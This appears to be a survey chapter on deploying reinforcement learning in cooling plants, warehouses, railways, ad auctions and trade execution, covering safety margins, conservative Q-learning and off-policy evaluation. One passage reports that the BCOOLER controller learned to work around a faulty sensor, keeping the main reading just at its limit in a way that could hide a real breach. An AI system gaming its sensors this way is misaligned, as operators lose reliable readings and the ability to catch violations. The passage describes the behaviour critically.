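A plant with dozens of sensors may be too complicated for a shield with proven bounds. Another option is to train several networks to predict the quantity that has a limit, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If $\mu$ is their average prediction for an action, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between them and $u$ the limit, the program keeps the action only if

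$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. If no action passes, control returns to the incumbent.

Suppose ten networks forecast how many pallets will remain in the cold store, using information such as whether the lorry has set off. With $\alpha = 1$, three evenings might look like this:

| Evening | Average forecast | Standard deviation | Largest order allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
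| Lorry on its way | 30 | 2 | 68 |
| Lorry broken down | 60 | 6 | 34 |
| Stock records corrupted | 85 | 20 | None: return to the old ordering rule |

The margin is wider after a breakdown because the networks were trained on fewer examples of breakdowns. But the spread of their forecasts doesn't measure the risk of overflow. If breakdowns came without warning, all ten networks could learn to forecast the average, 33 pallets. Their forecasts would then be close together, allowing an order of almost 67 pallets, which would overflow the store on every morning after a failed collection.

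### Cooling two commercial sites

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested a margin and fallback of this kind on real cooling plants. Their system, BCOOLER, ran for about three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings for chillers, pumps and cooling towers, and its reward was the negative of the energy used. The existing controller was Trane's rule-based system.

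The plants had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings, such as water temperature. BCOOLER could guarantee that it kept the 59 limits on settings, because a program can check a setting before sending it. The sensor readings also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so Luo and colleagues could not guarantee the other 24 limits.

At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the 59 limits. Ten networks predicted each combination's energy use and the most extreme value, over the next 15 minutes, of each reading that had a limit. The program discarded any combination for which a predicted reading, plus one standard deviation, crossed its limit. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of steps it explored, favouring remaining combinations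 whose energy use was uncertain.

Control returned to Trane's system automatically if no combination passed or if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff on either side could switch BCOOLER off at any time, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The building's own control system also checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

To measure the savings, the team alternated the two controllers daily, discarded the first two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and broke the limits on readings about as often as the existing controller. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. Savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was near full capacity, so the figures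 may not hold for a whole summer.

Besides using the margin, the team had to work with Trane to relax some of the limits, which contradicted each other and left no permitted settings. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so a hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run.

The training data caused a more dangerous problem. The old controller had used nearly the same settings throughout, so early networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and other conditions. Such networks can all make the same wrong prediction, and the margin then doesn't reveal the error. The team tested the networks against known physical relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when demand is low. For the networks to learn some of these relationships, the team had to discard the old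 controller's data, even though there was about ten times as much of it as there was data from BCOOLER.

BCOOLER also learned to work around faulty sensors. When a chiller's sensor read 2°F too high, BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F, the limit. This saved energy, but if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water could have been too warm without a recorded breach. The trials were too short to test the system with individual safeguards removed, so they support the design as a whole but don't show how much the margin contributed.

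### Warehouse robots

Most research on warehouse robots leaves collision avoidance to conventional software. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, trained one policy to assign each worker to a zone and others to choose an item within it. A preset controller then moved the worker along the shortest path. All the experiments ran in simulators, where the simulated human pickers went wherever their policy sent them. The results therefore don't show how a robot would respond when a person steps into an aisle.

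Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to live evidence in *SOAR*. With the robot company Geekplus, they trained a policy for robots that carry shelves to human pickers. Whenever a robot becomes free, picks up a shelf or finishes a delivery, the policy chooses its next destination in under a tenth of a second. In simulations based on 31 days of warehouse records, the policy finished all orders 7.5% sooner than the strongest alternative. A seven-day trial in a working warehouse also showed gains, but the alternatives ran in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the site, so the measured difference includes any error in that copy.

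*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies RL closer to the robots' movements. A conventional planner finds a path for one robot at a time, and each robot must avoid the paths already planned. The order matters because a robot planned early may block a corridor that ten others need. RL proposes several orders, and the planner tries them all and keeps the best. If some robots still have no clear path, a repair step makes robots wait until no two would collide.

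In simulated warehouses, this approach moved 25% more goods on average than random orders did. Zheng and colleagues point out that the repair step guarantees safety but not progress. If four robots in a loop each need to move into the next one's place, all four may wait indefinitely.

| | Ran live? | Performance as the number of vehicles grew | What kept robots apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krnjaic and colleagues | No | Lead over the best conventional rule fell from 14% with 8 vehicles to 11% with 16 | Preset navigation controller, with no proven guarantee |
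| Tang and colleagues | Seven days | Lead fell from 19% with 15 robots to 12% with 25, on made-up orders | Navigation software outside the policy |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Planning work grows in proportion to the number of robots | Conventional planner and repair step |

The falling leads are only weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the larger tests also had more orders or bigger layouts. In a second simulator, the lead of Krnjaic and colleagues' method stayed at 27% to 28% as the fleet grew from 8 vehicles to 14. But Tang and colleagues' largest simulation had only 25 robots, and they describe real warehouses with hundreds.

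RL can also control the flow of parcels. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) trained a policy on logged data to decide when to slow one stage of a warehouse so that later stages could keep up. It estimates a 23% improvement in long-term reward, but no live trial supports that figure. The estimate comes from fitted-Q evaluation, which ranked policies no better than guessing in Rawat's simulated market.

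### Trains and the lead of conventional planners

Trains have fewer ways around a blockage than warehouse robots. The Flatland competitions, which Swiss Federal Railways helped to set up, compared RL with conventional planning on a simulated railway. Each cell of track holds one train, and the simulator blocks any move into an occupied cell. A bad policy can't cause a crash, but it can leave two trains facing each other on a single track, with every train behind them stuck. A conventional planner won the 2020 competition, ahead of the best RL entry, and could plan routes for thousands of trains within minutes. It planned one train's route at a time, in order of priority, the same basic method that Zheng and colleagues later combined with RL. The contests were all simulated, so they are not evidence of RL running a real railway.

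Conventional methods also won the League of Robot Runners, a 2023 contest for robot fleets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that learned methods have not consistently beaten the best conventional planners, although other researchers have since scaled an imitation-trained policy to ten thousand robots.

AI can also improve a conventional planner without RL. In *Late Autumn* (2026), agents built on large language models adapted a general robot planner to a model of one existing warehouse and raised its throughput by 22% to 60%. The changes reach physical robots only after an engineer understands and trusts them. Engineers can read changes to the planner's code line by line, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

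## Auction bidding: choosing a policy before it spends real money

When someone opens a web page with an advertising slot, an automated auction chooses the advert. A large platform runs thousands of these auctions a second, so most advertisers set a budget and let the platform's software bid for them. A bad bidding policy wastes the advertisers' money. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* that at this scale even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

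A team at Meta used RL only to tune a bidding rule that was already in use, so nobody had to trust a neural network to set the bids. In two live tests, the tuned rule improved Meta's main performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%. The hard part was judging whether a new policy was good before launching it.

### A rule with a couple dozen settings

Once a minute, Meta's software sets a bid level for each campaign. The auction system then scales it by the chance that a particular viewer will respond to the advert. The rule that sets the level is a formula with a couple dozen adjustable numbers. Meta doesn't publish it, but Korenkevych and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler rule called a PI controller:

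$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + K_p\, e + K_i\, E$$

Here $b$ is the bid, $e$ is how far spending has fallen behind schedule, and $E$ is the sum of the values of $e$ so far. Suppose half the day's advertising opportunities have passed but the campaign has spent only 40% of its budget, so $e = 0.1$, and $E$ has reached 0.6. With $K_p = 0.5$ and $K_i = 0.1$, a bid of 2.00 rises by 0.05 + 0.06, to 2.11. For this rule, RL would adjust $K_p$ and $K_i$ but not the formula.

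Training uses two neural networks. One, the *critic*, estimates the future value of making a given bid in a given situation. The other sets how much the policy's bids vary at random during training. After training, Meta discards both networks and puts only the new settings into the live system, which runs as fast as before. Because the critic is used only in training, it can use information that the bidding rule can't.

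With this design, RL can only find policies that fit the existing formula. If the best response to a busy evening needs a term that the formula lacks, training cannot add it.

### Paying for exploration

The old rule always makes the same bid in the same situation, so its logs contain no evidence about other bids. Somebody has to try them with real money. *DRIVE* (2026), a paper on automated bidding, calls learning in the live system generally impractical for this reason and describes offline RL as the dominant approach. But offline RL still needs varied data, and Meta paid for a limited amount of it by adding random noise to the old rule's bids:

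$$\text{bid} = F(s)\,(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.05^2), \quad -0.5 \le \varepsilon \le 0.5$$

$F(s)$ is the old rule's bid in situation $s$. If that bid is $2.00, about two thirds of the noisy bids fall between $1.90 and $2.10, and none can fall outside $1.00 to $3.00. The noise is a percentage because sensible bids differ by orders of magnitude between campaigns, so a fixed ten cents would be too much for the smallest bids and hardly change the largest. In practice, the small standard deviation kept the bids safe, since the 50% limit is ten standard deviations from the centre and almost never applied.

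Even this noise lowered performance by about 0.5%. Korenkevych and colleagues say this was close to the largest drop they could accept for two weeks on a small share of traffic. They collected about 1.2 billion bidding decisions from 200,000 week-long campaigns.

Meta found its noise level by trying several. A team at Alibaba tried to calculate a safe level in advance. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, prove that, under certain assumptions, changing one bid by a small amount can change a campaign's total value by at most $L$ times that amount. If a policy explores for $\Delta T$ steps and stays within $\xi$ of the trusted bid, then, leaving out discounting,

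$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \xi\, L\, \Delta T$$

Suppose a campaign is worth 1,000, $L$ is 40 and the policy explores for ten steps. To risk no more than 2% of the campaign's value, it must keep its bids within 20 / (40 × 10) = 0.05 of the trusted bid. This limit is reliable only if $L$ is accurate, and $L$ depends on how quickly the number of auctions won rises with the bid. If many rivals bid exactly 2.00, raising a bid from 1.99 to 2.01 could win far more auctions than the assumptions allow.

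### Conservative Q-learning

Offline RL tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, such as a $5.00 bid in a campaign where no bid has gone above $2.50. If the policy were learning live, it would make the bid and lose money, and that loss would correct the estimate. Offline, the error stays and inflates the estimated values of earlier situations that lead to that bid.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lowers these estimates on purpose. The name comes from $Q(s,a)$, the standard symbol for the value of action $a$ in state $s$. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

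$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

The last term makes $Q$ fit the outcomes in the log. The first term lowers the value of the actions that the new policy, $\pi$, would choose and raises the value of those in the log. If a table holds the values instead of a network, the result is simple. Each action's value changes by

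$$-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is how often the log contains that action in that state.

Under CQL, an action that was rare in the log needs a bigger advantage before the policy will favour it. Suppose 90% of the logged bids were $2.00 and 10% were $2.50, and their values estimated from the data are 10.0 and 10.5. The policy in training currently bids $2.50 80% of the time, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The value of the $2.50 bid falls by 0.1 × (0.8/0.1 − 1) = 0.7, to 9.8, while the value of the $2.00 bid rises slightly, to 10.08, so training moves the policy back towards $2.00. If the log had contained the two bids equally often, the values would have been 10.44 for $2.50 and 10.06 for $2.00, and the policy would have kept the higher bid.

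Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. But the estimate covers only situations that appear in the log, and the researchers note that unfamiliar ones may still arise when the policy is used.

Meta adapted CQL to auctions. Standard CQL samples bids from the whole possible range when it calculates the penalty, which wastes computing time on bids such as $50 in a campaign that needs two cents. Korenkevych and colleagues sampled only within 50% of the old rule's bid. They also trained the critic for 300,000 updates before letting the policy change, so that the policy would learn from reasonable estimates from the start.

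### Deciding when to stop training

Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, or saved versions of the policy, and a later checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one. Korenkevych and colleagues could score a checkpoint only with a live A/B test, and many teams at Meta share the slots for these tests. So they used a simulator, built earlier for testing bidding rules, to look for a training recipe that worked almost regardless of when training stopped.

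The team tested checkpoints on 100 simulated campaigns, ten times each. With a weak penalty, performance fluctuated during training, so the quality of the final policy would have depended on luck. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy barely changed. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it outperformed the old rule by more than 0.5% from 400,000 updates onwards. The team then trained a new policy on Meta's real logs with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 600,000 updates.

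A simulator can be less accurate when it is used to choose training settings than when it is used to choose a policy. It must correctly identify which settings make training stable, even if it mispredicts how much money a particular policy will make. The simulated campaigns lasted a day and the real ones up to a week, so choosing the settings still involved some guesswork.

| Live test | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
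|---|---|---|
| Before launch | +0.17% | 0.05% to 0.30% |
| After launch | +0.16% | 0.03% to 0.27% |

Each test lasted a week and covered about 50 billion advert views. The second, which Meta calls a "back-test", was also a live experiment, in which most traffic used the new settings and a test group went back to the old ones. Both intervals narrowly exclude zero. If the tests were independent, the combined interval for the gain is about 0.08% to 0.25%, well below the 0.5% gain in the simulator.

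If Meta added noise to 5% of its traffic, a 0.17% gain on all traffic still recovers the cost of the two weeks of exploration in about two days. But the advertisers in that 5% bore the cost of a gain that all advertisers shared.

### A simulator that ranked policies badly

Alibaba's experience shows the risk of using a simulator to choose a bidding policy. Mou and colleagues scored ten policies in a simulator built from past auctions, then ran all ten in live A/B tests.

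| Rank in simulator | Change in live test | Rank in live test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.50% | 9 |
| 2 | +3.10% | 6 |
| 3 (tied) | −3.20% | 10 |
| 3 (tied) | +1.20% | 7 |
| 5 | +4.30% | 2 (tied) |
| 6 | +4.30% | 2 (tied) |
| 7 | +4.40% | 1 |
| 8 | −1.50% | 8 |
| 9 | +3.60% | 5 |
| 10 | +3.80% | 4 |

The rankings have a correlation of about −0.47. With only ten policies, that could be chance, so it doesn't prove that the simulator was worse than guessing. But a company would have lost 2.5% by launching the policy the simulator ranked first, and gained 3.8% by launching the one it ranked last.

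Mou and colleagues give two main reasons. The simulator kept market prices fixed, whereas real prices depend on everyone's bids and change when a policy changes. It also included only the final auction. Alibaba's real system first uses rough estimates to cut about a million adverts to about a hundred, so the simulator could award a slot to an advert that would never have reached the final auction. The team concluded that improving the simulator would help very little and that it was better to collect live data within the safe range of bids.

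### Three ways to evaluate a policy from logs

Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid such a simulator by working from logged decisions. Suppose an old policy chose between a low and a high bid at random, bidding high 20% of the time. The log holds 100 auctions, and the 20 high bids earned £5 each on average. We want to use this log to estimate how much a policy would earn if it always bid high.

A *fitted value model*, also called the direct method, learns from the log to predict the profit from each bid, then averages its predictions for the new policy's choices. If the new policy always bids high and the model predicts £6 for a high bid, the estimate is £6. These estimates vary little from one log to the next, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the size of this error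 is generally hard to work out from the data.

*Importance sampling* gives each logged auction a weight, $w$, equal to the new policy's probability of making that bid divided by the old policy's probability. A high bid has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and a low bid has a weight of zero. The estimate is 20 × 5 × £5 / 100 = £5. The estimate is right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and the old policy had some chance of making every bid the new policy might make. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) notes that no weighting can help with an action the old policy never took.

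The *doubly robust* method starts from the model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + w\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the model's prediction for the new policy, $r$ is the logged profit and $\hat R(s,a)$ is the model's prediction for that bid. The model overestimated the profit on each of the 20 high bids by £1, so the average estimate is £6 − 20 × 5 × £1 / 100 = £5. The method also works if the model is right and the probabilities are wrong. If someone had recorded the chance of a high bid as 25%, each weight would be 4 and importance sampling would give £4. With a correct model, the correction would average zero and the doubly robust estimate would still be £5.

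Jiang and Li extended this method to sequences of decisions and proposed it as a safety check before deployment. A company can calculate a confidence interval for the new policy's performance and reject the policy if the lower bound is too low. The check has to use a separate log from the one used for training, because a policy will look too good on the data it was trained on.

### How many records really count

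Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few records carry most of the weight. A common warning sign is the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all 100 records have a weight of 1, the result is 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the result is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. The hundred records then contain about as much information as four records collected under the new policy.

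*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) warns that this formula is only a rough guide. Its value never falls below 1, even when the estimate is worthless. It also depends only on the weights, although the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and badly for another.

Importance weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a policy bids 1% higher than Meta's old rule, with the same 5% noise, the logs keep 96% of their effective sample size for a single bid. But the policy bids every minute, so only 9% remains after an hour and less than 0.01% after four hours. Meta's campaigns last up to a week, so importance sampling over whole campaigns was unusable, even with 200,000 of them.

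### Why random discounts were not enough

All three methods can fail in Rawat's simulated market, where customers compare their discount with the average so far. Each of the three logs held 500 runs of 40 customers. One contained only random discounts. Another came from a single incumbent rule that maximised immediate profit, with 30% of its discounts chosen at random. The last mixed seven past pricing rules, each with the same share of random discounts. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the six candidate policies and the true ranking.

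| Method | Random discounts | One incumbent rule | Seven past rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value model | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Importance sampling | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |

The random log lacked the situations that the best policy creates. With six discount levels from zero to 25%, the running average discount after 20 customers was between about 9% and 16% in 95% of random runs. The best candidate policy charged 70% of customers full price and gave the rest a random discount, so its running average settled near 4%. The fitted model had to extrapolate how customers behave at that average.

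The model's estimates were wrong enough to reverse the order of the policies. The best candidate was worth 3.95 per run, but the model's average estimate was 3.72. The incumbent rule was worth 3.61, but the model estimated 3.80. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate lost 0.21 on average, out of a gap of 0.34 between the best and worst candidates. With the log from seven past rules, the loss fell to 0.04.

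Importance sampling failed on the random log for a different reason. The best candidate charged full price 75% of the time, compared with one time in six in the random log, so each full-price customer multiplied a run's weight by 4.5 and each discounted customer multiplied it by 0.3. Replacing one discounted customer with a full-price one made a run count 15 times as much. As a result, the run with the most full-price customers had most of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 1.5 out of 500.

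Importance sampling worked well only for policies that had already been tried. In the log from seven past rules, the effective sample size for charging full price rose to 69, close to the 71 runs expected from one rule, because one of the seven rules was to charge full price and importance sampling could use its runs. A candidate trained with CQL matched none of the past rules, and its effective sample size was still 1.5.

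Meta's logs probably have a similar gap, because they contain small variations on a single rule. They show what happens when one bid is 5% higher, but not what state a campaign reaches after a week of consistently higher bids. This gap is a good reason to keep the new policy close to the old one, as CQL does. The gap also limits how much Meta can gain from each round of data collection.

### Pinterest's one-day decisions

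*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) made off-policy evaluation easier by simplifying the decision. Pinterest already used a controller like the one above to adjust bids every few seconds. Once a day, RL now picks a multiplier for each campaign's $K_p$ and another for its $K_i$. Each multiplier has three options, for example 0.8, 1 and 1.2, which gives nine combinations. No campaign can therefore move far from the standard settings, even if training goes badly.

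Pinterest sets aside part of each campaign's budget, with its own group of users, for choosing among the nine combinations at random, so a bad choice can't use up the rest of the budget. The system treats each day as a separate decision, so no weight can exceed 9 and weights are never multiplied together across days. If a policy always picks one combination per situation, only the records where the random choice matched the policy's can be used to evaluate it. That is about a ninth of them, so 90,000 campaign-days of random data would count as about 10,000.

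The drawback is that a one-day decision doesn't account for money saved today being available tomorrow. Pinterest handles this with a fixed schedule that gives more weight to cheap clicks early in a campaign and to spending the remaining budget near the end. The team used importance sampling to compare three schedules on campaigns in their last week.

| Schedule | Revenue | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
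| Sudden switch on the last day | −1.11% | −1.23% |
| S-shaped change | +1.41% | +0.49% |
| Steady change | +0.05% | −0.34% |

Zhou and colleagues chose the steady schedule because it was the only one that lowered costs without lowering revenue. In a seven-day A/B test, cost per click fell by a statistically significant 0.25% and revenue stayed flat. These results are close to the offline estimate, although the live test included campaigns at every stage. They didn't test the other schedules live, so it is unclear whether importance sampling ranked the three correctly.

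For two months after launch, Pinterest kept a small share of traffic on the standard settings. Compared with that traffic, cost per click under RL was 0.98% lower for campaigns with at least a week left and 0.72% lower for the rest. The comparison group was too small for a significance test, so these figures mainly suggest that the gain did not disappear. Pinterest also continues the random exploration, which provides fresh data for evaluating the next policy.

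### When a thousand adverts learn at once

All these methods evaluate one new policy in a market that otherwise stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) shows what can happen when many bidders learn together, using policies trained for adverts in Alibaba's shopping search. Every hour, a policy set one number, which the system multiplied by each viewer's estimated chance of buying to get the bid. The old system used a fixed bid for each keyword.

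The choice to make decisions hourly came from testing before launch. In simulation, an earlier method that learned from individual auctions raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 250% on the day it was trained on but lowered them by 10% on a different day, because it had overfitted to the training day's traffic. The hourly version raised them by 120% on the training day and 99% on the other.

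Zhao and colleagues first ran the hourly version live on ten adverts that shared no keywords and so didn't bid against each other. The average gain was 35.04%, about a third of the simulated figure, and individual results ranged from −9.79% to +65.19%. They then tried a thousand adverts that did compete, and the gain fell to 6.29%.

Competition would explain much of that fall. Suppose clicks cost 1 yuan in the evening and 0.50 yuan at night, and lead to purchases equally often. One advertiser who moves a budget of 100 yuan to the night gets 200 clicks instead of 100. If a thousand advertisers do the same, they bid up the night price until it is no longer cheaper. A simulator with fixed prices would still predict twice as many clicks for each of them.

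But the two tests also used different adverts, and Zhao and colleagues only suggest competition as a possible cause. They ran a third version on the same thousand adverts, which allows a better comparison. In this version, each policy's reward included the total purchases of all the adverts as well as its own, so taking a sale from another advert no longer counted as a pure gain. This raised the improvement from 6.29% to 13.01%. The test took place on a single day and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact ratio between the two improvements means little.

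The results don't suggest that the competing bidders learned to collude at the platform's expense by keeping prices down together, though a shared reward could encourage this. The price per click fell by only 0.74% with the shared reward, compared with 3.36% with separate rewards. Almost all of the shared reward's larger gain came from a 12.62% rise in the share of clicks that led to a purchase, which suggests that the adverts were reaching more suitable customers.

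## Executing large share orders: what is known about live use at banks

A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares can't sell them all at once without driving down the price. It usually gives the order to a bank, whose software splits it into small pieces and sells them over minutes, hours or days. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) and JPMorgan say they have used RL to do this with real client orders. But outsiders can only check results from recorded data and simulators, which often don't accurately reflect how the market reacts to a large order.

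### Measuring the cost of an order

One way to measure the cost is to compare the average price a client gets with the *arrival price*, the market price when the bank received the order. Traders call the difference *slippage* or *implementation shortfall* and measure it in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Suppose a fund buys 100,000 shares at an average of $50.05, and the arrival price was $50.00. Its slippage is 10 basis points, or $5,000 on a $5 million order.

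The other common benchmark is the *volume-weighted average price* (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the share over the period, weighted by trade size. It shows whether the bank did better or worse than the market, but it can hide the effect of the client's own order. Suppose the arrival price is $100.00 and the fund's buying pushes the day's VWAP up to $100.20. A bank that also pays $100.20 has no slippage against VWAP, but 20 basis points against the arrival price.

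Trading fast moves the price, while trading slowly gives the price more time to move for other reasons. In 2000, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss wrote this trade-off as a formula. If $E(x)$ is the average cost of a schedule $x$ and $V(x)$ is the variance of that cost, the best schedule is the one that minimises

$$E(x) + \lambda V(x)$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the client dislikes risk. Suppose selling within an hour costs 20 basis points on average with a standard deviation of 10, and selling over the whole day costs 8 with a standard deviation of 60. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the scores are 20.1 and 11.6, so the client should sell slowly. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 21 and 44, and the client should sell within the hour.

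The simplest schedules don't adjust to market conditions. A time-weighted (TWAP) schedule trades equal amounts at equal intervals, and a volume-weighted (VWAP) schedule trades more at times of day that are usually busy. RL could improve on them by changing the pace or price of orders as the market changes.

### The 2006 experiment

RL research on this problem goes back to *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006). Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns did part of the work at the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They trained policies on 12 months of records from INET, an electronic exchange for NASDAQ shares, and tested them on another six months. The records timed every order to the millisecond. The task was to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares of Amazon, Qualcomm or NVIDIA within two or eight minutes.

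The records let them rebuild the *limit order book*, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A *limit order* sets the worst price a trader will accept and may wait in the book, while a *market order* trades at once at whatever prices are available. The simplest version of the policy used only the time and number of shares remaining. At each of four or eight decision points, it set a limit price for all the remaining shares. When time ran out, a market order sold whatever was left.

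That forced sale at the end made training efficient because the program could work backwards from it. The program first calculated the cost of the final market order for each number of remaining shares, then found the best price one step earlier, and so on to the start. It also assumed that its own trades had no effect on the later order book. As in Amazon's replay of past demand, this assumption let the program test many choices on the same records. At each recorded moment, it could try every possible price with 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 shares left.

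Nevmyvaka and colleagues compared the policies with a "submit and leave" strategy, in which the trader places an order at one good limit price, waits until time runs out and then sells the rest at the market price. The policies cut trading costs by 27% to 35%. They had learned to start with a good limit price and move to worse ones as time ran short, which avoided expensive market orders at the end.

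Adding information about the market lowered costs by up to another 13% on average, and the paper reports a total improvement of around 50%. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was the most useful single addition. The imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders predicted future costs but improved results by only 0.13%, because the best price to ask for was the same whatever the imbalance.

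The tests were stricter than the training because each simulated trade stayed in the order book and affected later ones. But the other traders' orders were replayed exactly as recorded, so they couldn't respond to the simulated trades. The paper also assumed no delays and negligible fees, and submit-and-leave is a weaker benchmark than a modern bank's software.

### Why replaying the order book flatters a policy

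Suppose 1,000 shares are on offer at each of $100.00, $100.01 and $100.02, and a policy buys 1,000 shares three times. If a replay restores the recorded order book after each purchase, the policy pays $100.00 every time. If the book doesn't refill, the policy pays $100.00, then $100.01, then $100.02. Other traders may also notice the buying. In the last column of the table, sellers respond by raising their remaining offers by a cent after each purchase.

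| Purchase | Replay restores the book | Book doesn't refill | Sellers also raise their prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 2 | $100.00 | $100.01 | $100.02 |
| 3 | $100.00 | $100.02 | $100.04 |
| **Average** | **$100.00** | **$100.01** | **$100.02** |

The replay therefore understates the cost by one basis point if the book doesn't refill, and by two if sellers react. That is only $30 or $60 on a $300,000 purchase, but the gains that researchers report for RL are often just a few basis points. Training in such a replay is worse than testing in it, because a policy that can buy any number of times at $100.00 gains nothing by slowing down and may learn to trade much too fast.

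Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained under the assumption in the first price column and tested under the one in the second. They took the good test results as evidence that the training assumption was roughly right. That inference is reasonable for small orders, but tests on recorded orders cannot show the reaction in the last column.

In a real market, new sellers may also arrive between purchases and bring the price back down. A replay doesn't show how fast this happens either, though that speed determines how long a policy should wait between trades. *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024) argues that RL works least well in systems that are very sensitive to every event and only partly visible. High-frequency trading is an example, since traders respond to one another almost instantly and the public data doesn't identify the traders.

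### Simulators that react

One alternative is a simulator where other programs trade as the rest of the market and respond to the policy's orders. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in ABIDES, a public simulator of this kind. Vittori works at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The policy was penalized for using up too many of the waiting orders or failing to complete its own order, and it beat a TWAP schedule in the simulator.

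A simpler option is to add a formula for market impact. In the simulator in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), each trade moves the price by an amount that grows with the square root of the trade's size, and the effect then fades. On 4,900 simulated orders worth $21 billion, the best policy had slippage of 2.13 basis points against the arrival price, compared with 5.23 for a VWAP schedule. The difference is about $1,300 on an average order of $4.3 million.

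The paper treats this result as evidence that the simulator is realistic, but a policy could also beat VWAP by exploiting an error in the formula. The formula explained just over 2% of the variation in new data from more than 400 US shares. A low figure is normal because prices move mostly for reasons other than impact, but it also means a wrong formula could fit the data almost as well as the right one.

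Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, used a simulator to measure something that nobody can observe in a real market. They ran the same simulated day twice with the same random numbers, once with the policy's orders and once without. The price in the run without the orders shows what would have happened anyway. For a purchase, the slippage then splits into two parts:

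$$\text{slippage} = \underbrace{(\bar p_{\text{without}} - p_{\text{start}})}_{\text{market risk}} + \underbrace{(\bar p_{\text{with}} - \bar p_{\text{without}})}_{\text{market impact}}$$

Here $p_{\text{start}}$ is the reference price, and the other two are average prices at the moments when the policy traded. The signs reverse for a sale. Suppose the reference price is $100.00, a policy sells at an average of $99.70, and the average price without its orders would have been $99.90. Of the 30 cents of slippage, 10 come from market risk and 20 from market impact.

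The task was to sell 5,000 units of a future on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index in 1,000 small orders. The policy received no information about the market and only chose when to concentrate its orders during the day, around either one peak or two. Olby and colleagues trained some versions to minimise total slippage and others to minimise impact alone. They fitted the simulator to data from 11 September 2023 for training and from the next day for testing. The table shows results for the two standard schedules and four of the six RL versions. Lower numbers are better, and negative numbers are gains.

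| Schedule | Market risk | Market impact | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWAP | −8.47 | 42.57 | 34.09 |
| VWAP | −5.33 | 40.90 | 35.58 |
| RL trained on slippage, one peak | −11.24 | 42.50 | 31.26 |
| RL trained on slippage, two peaks | −28.75 | 48.54 | 19.79 |
| RL trained on impact, one peak | −6.84 | 31.44 | 24.60 |
| RL trained on impact, two peaks | −2.67 | 30.89 | 28.22 |

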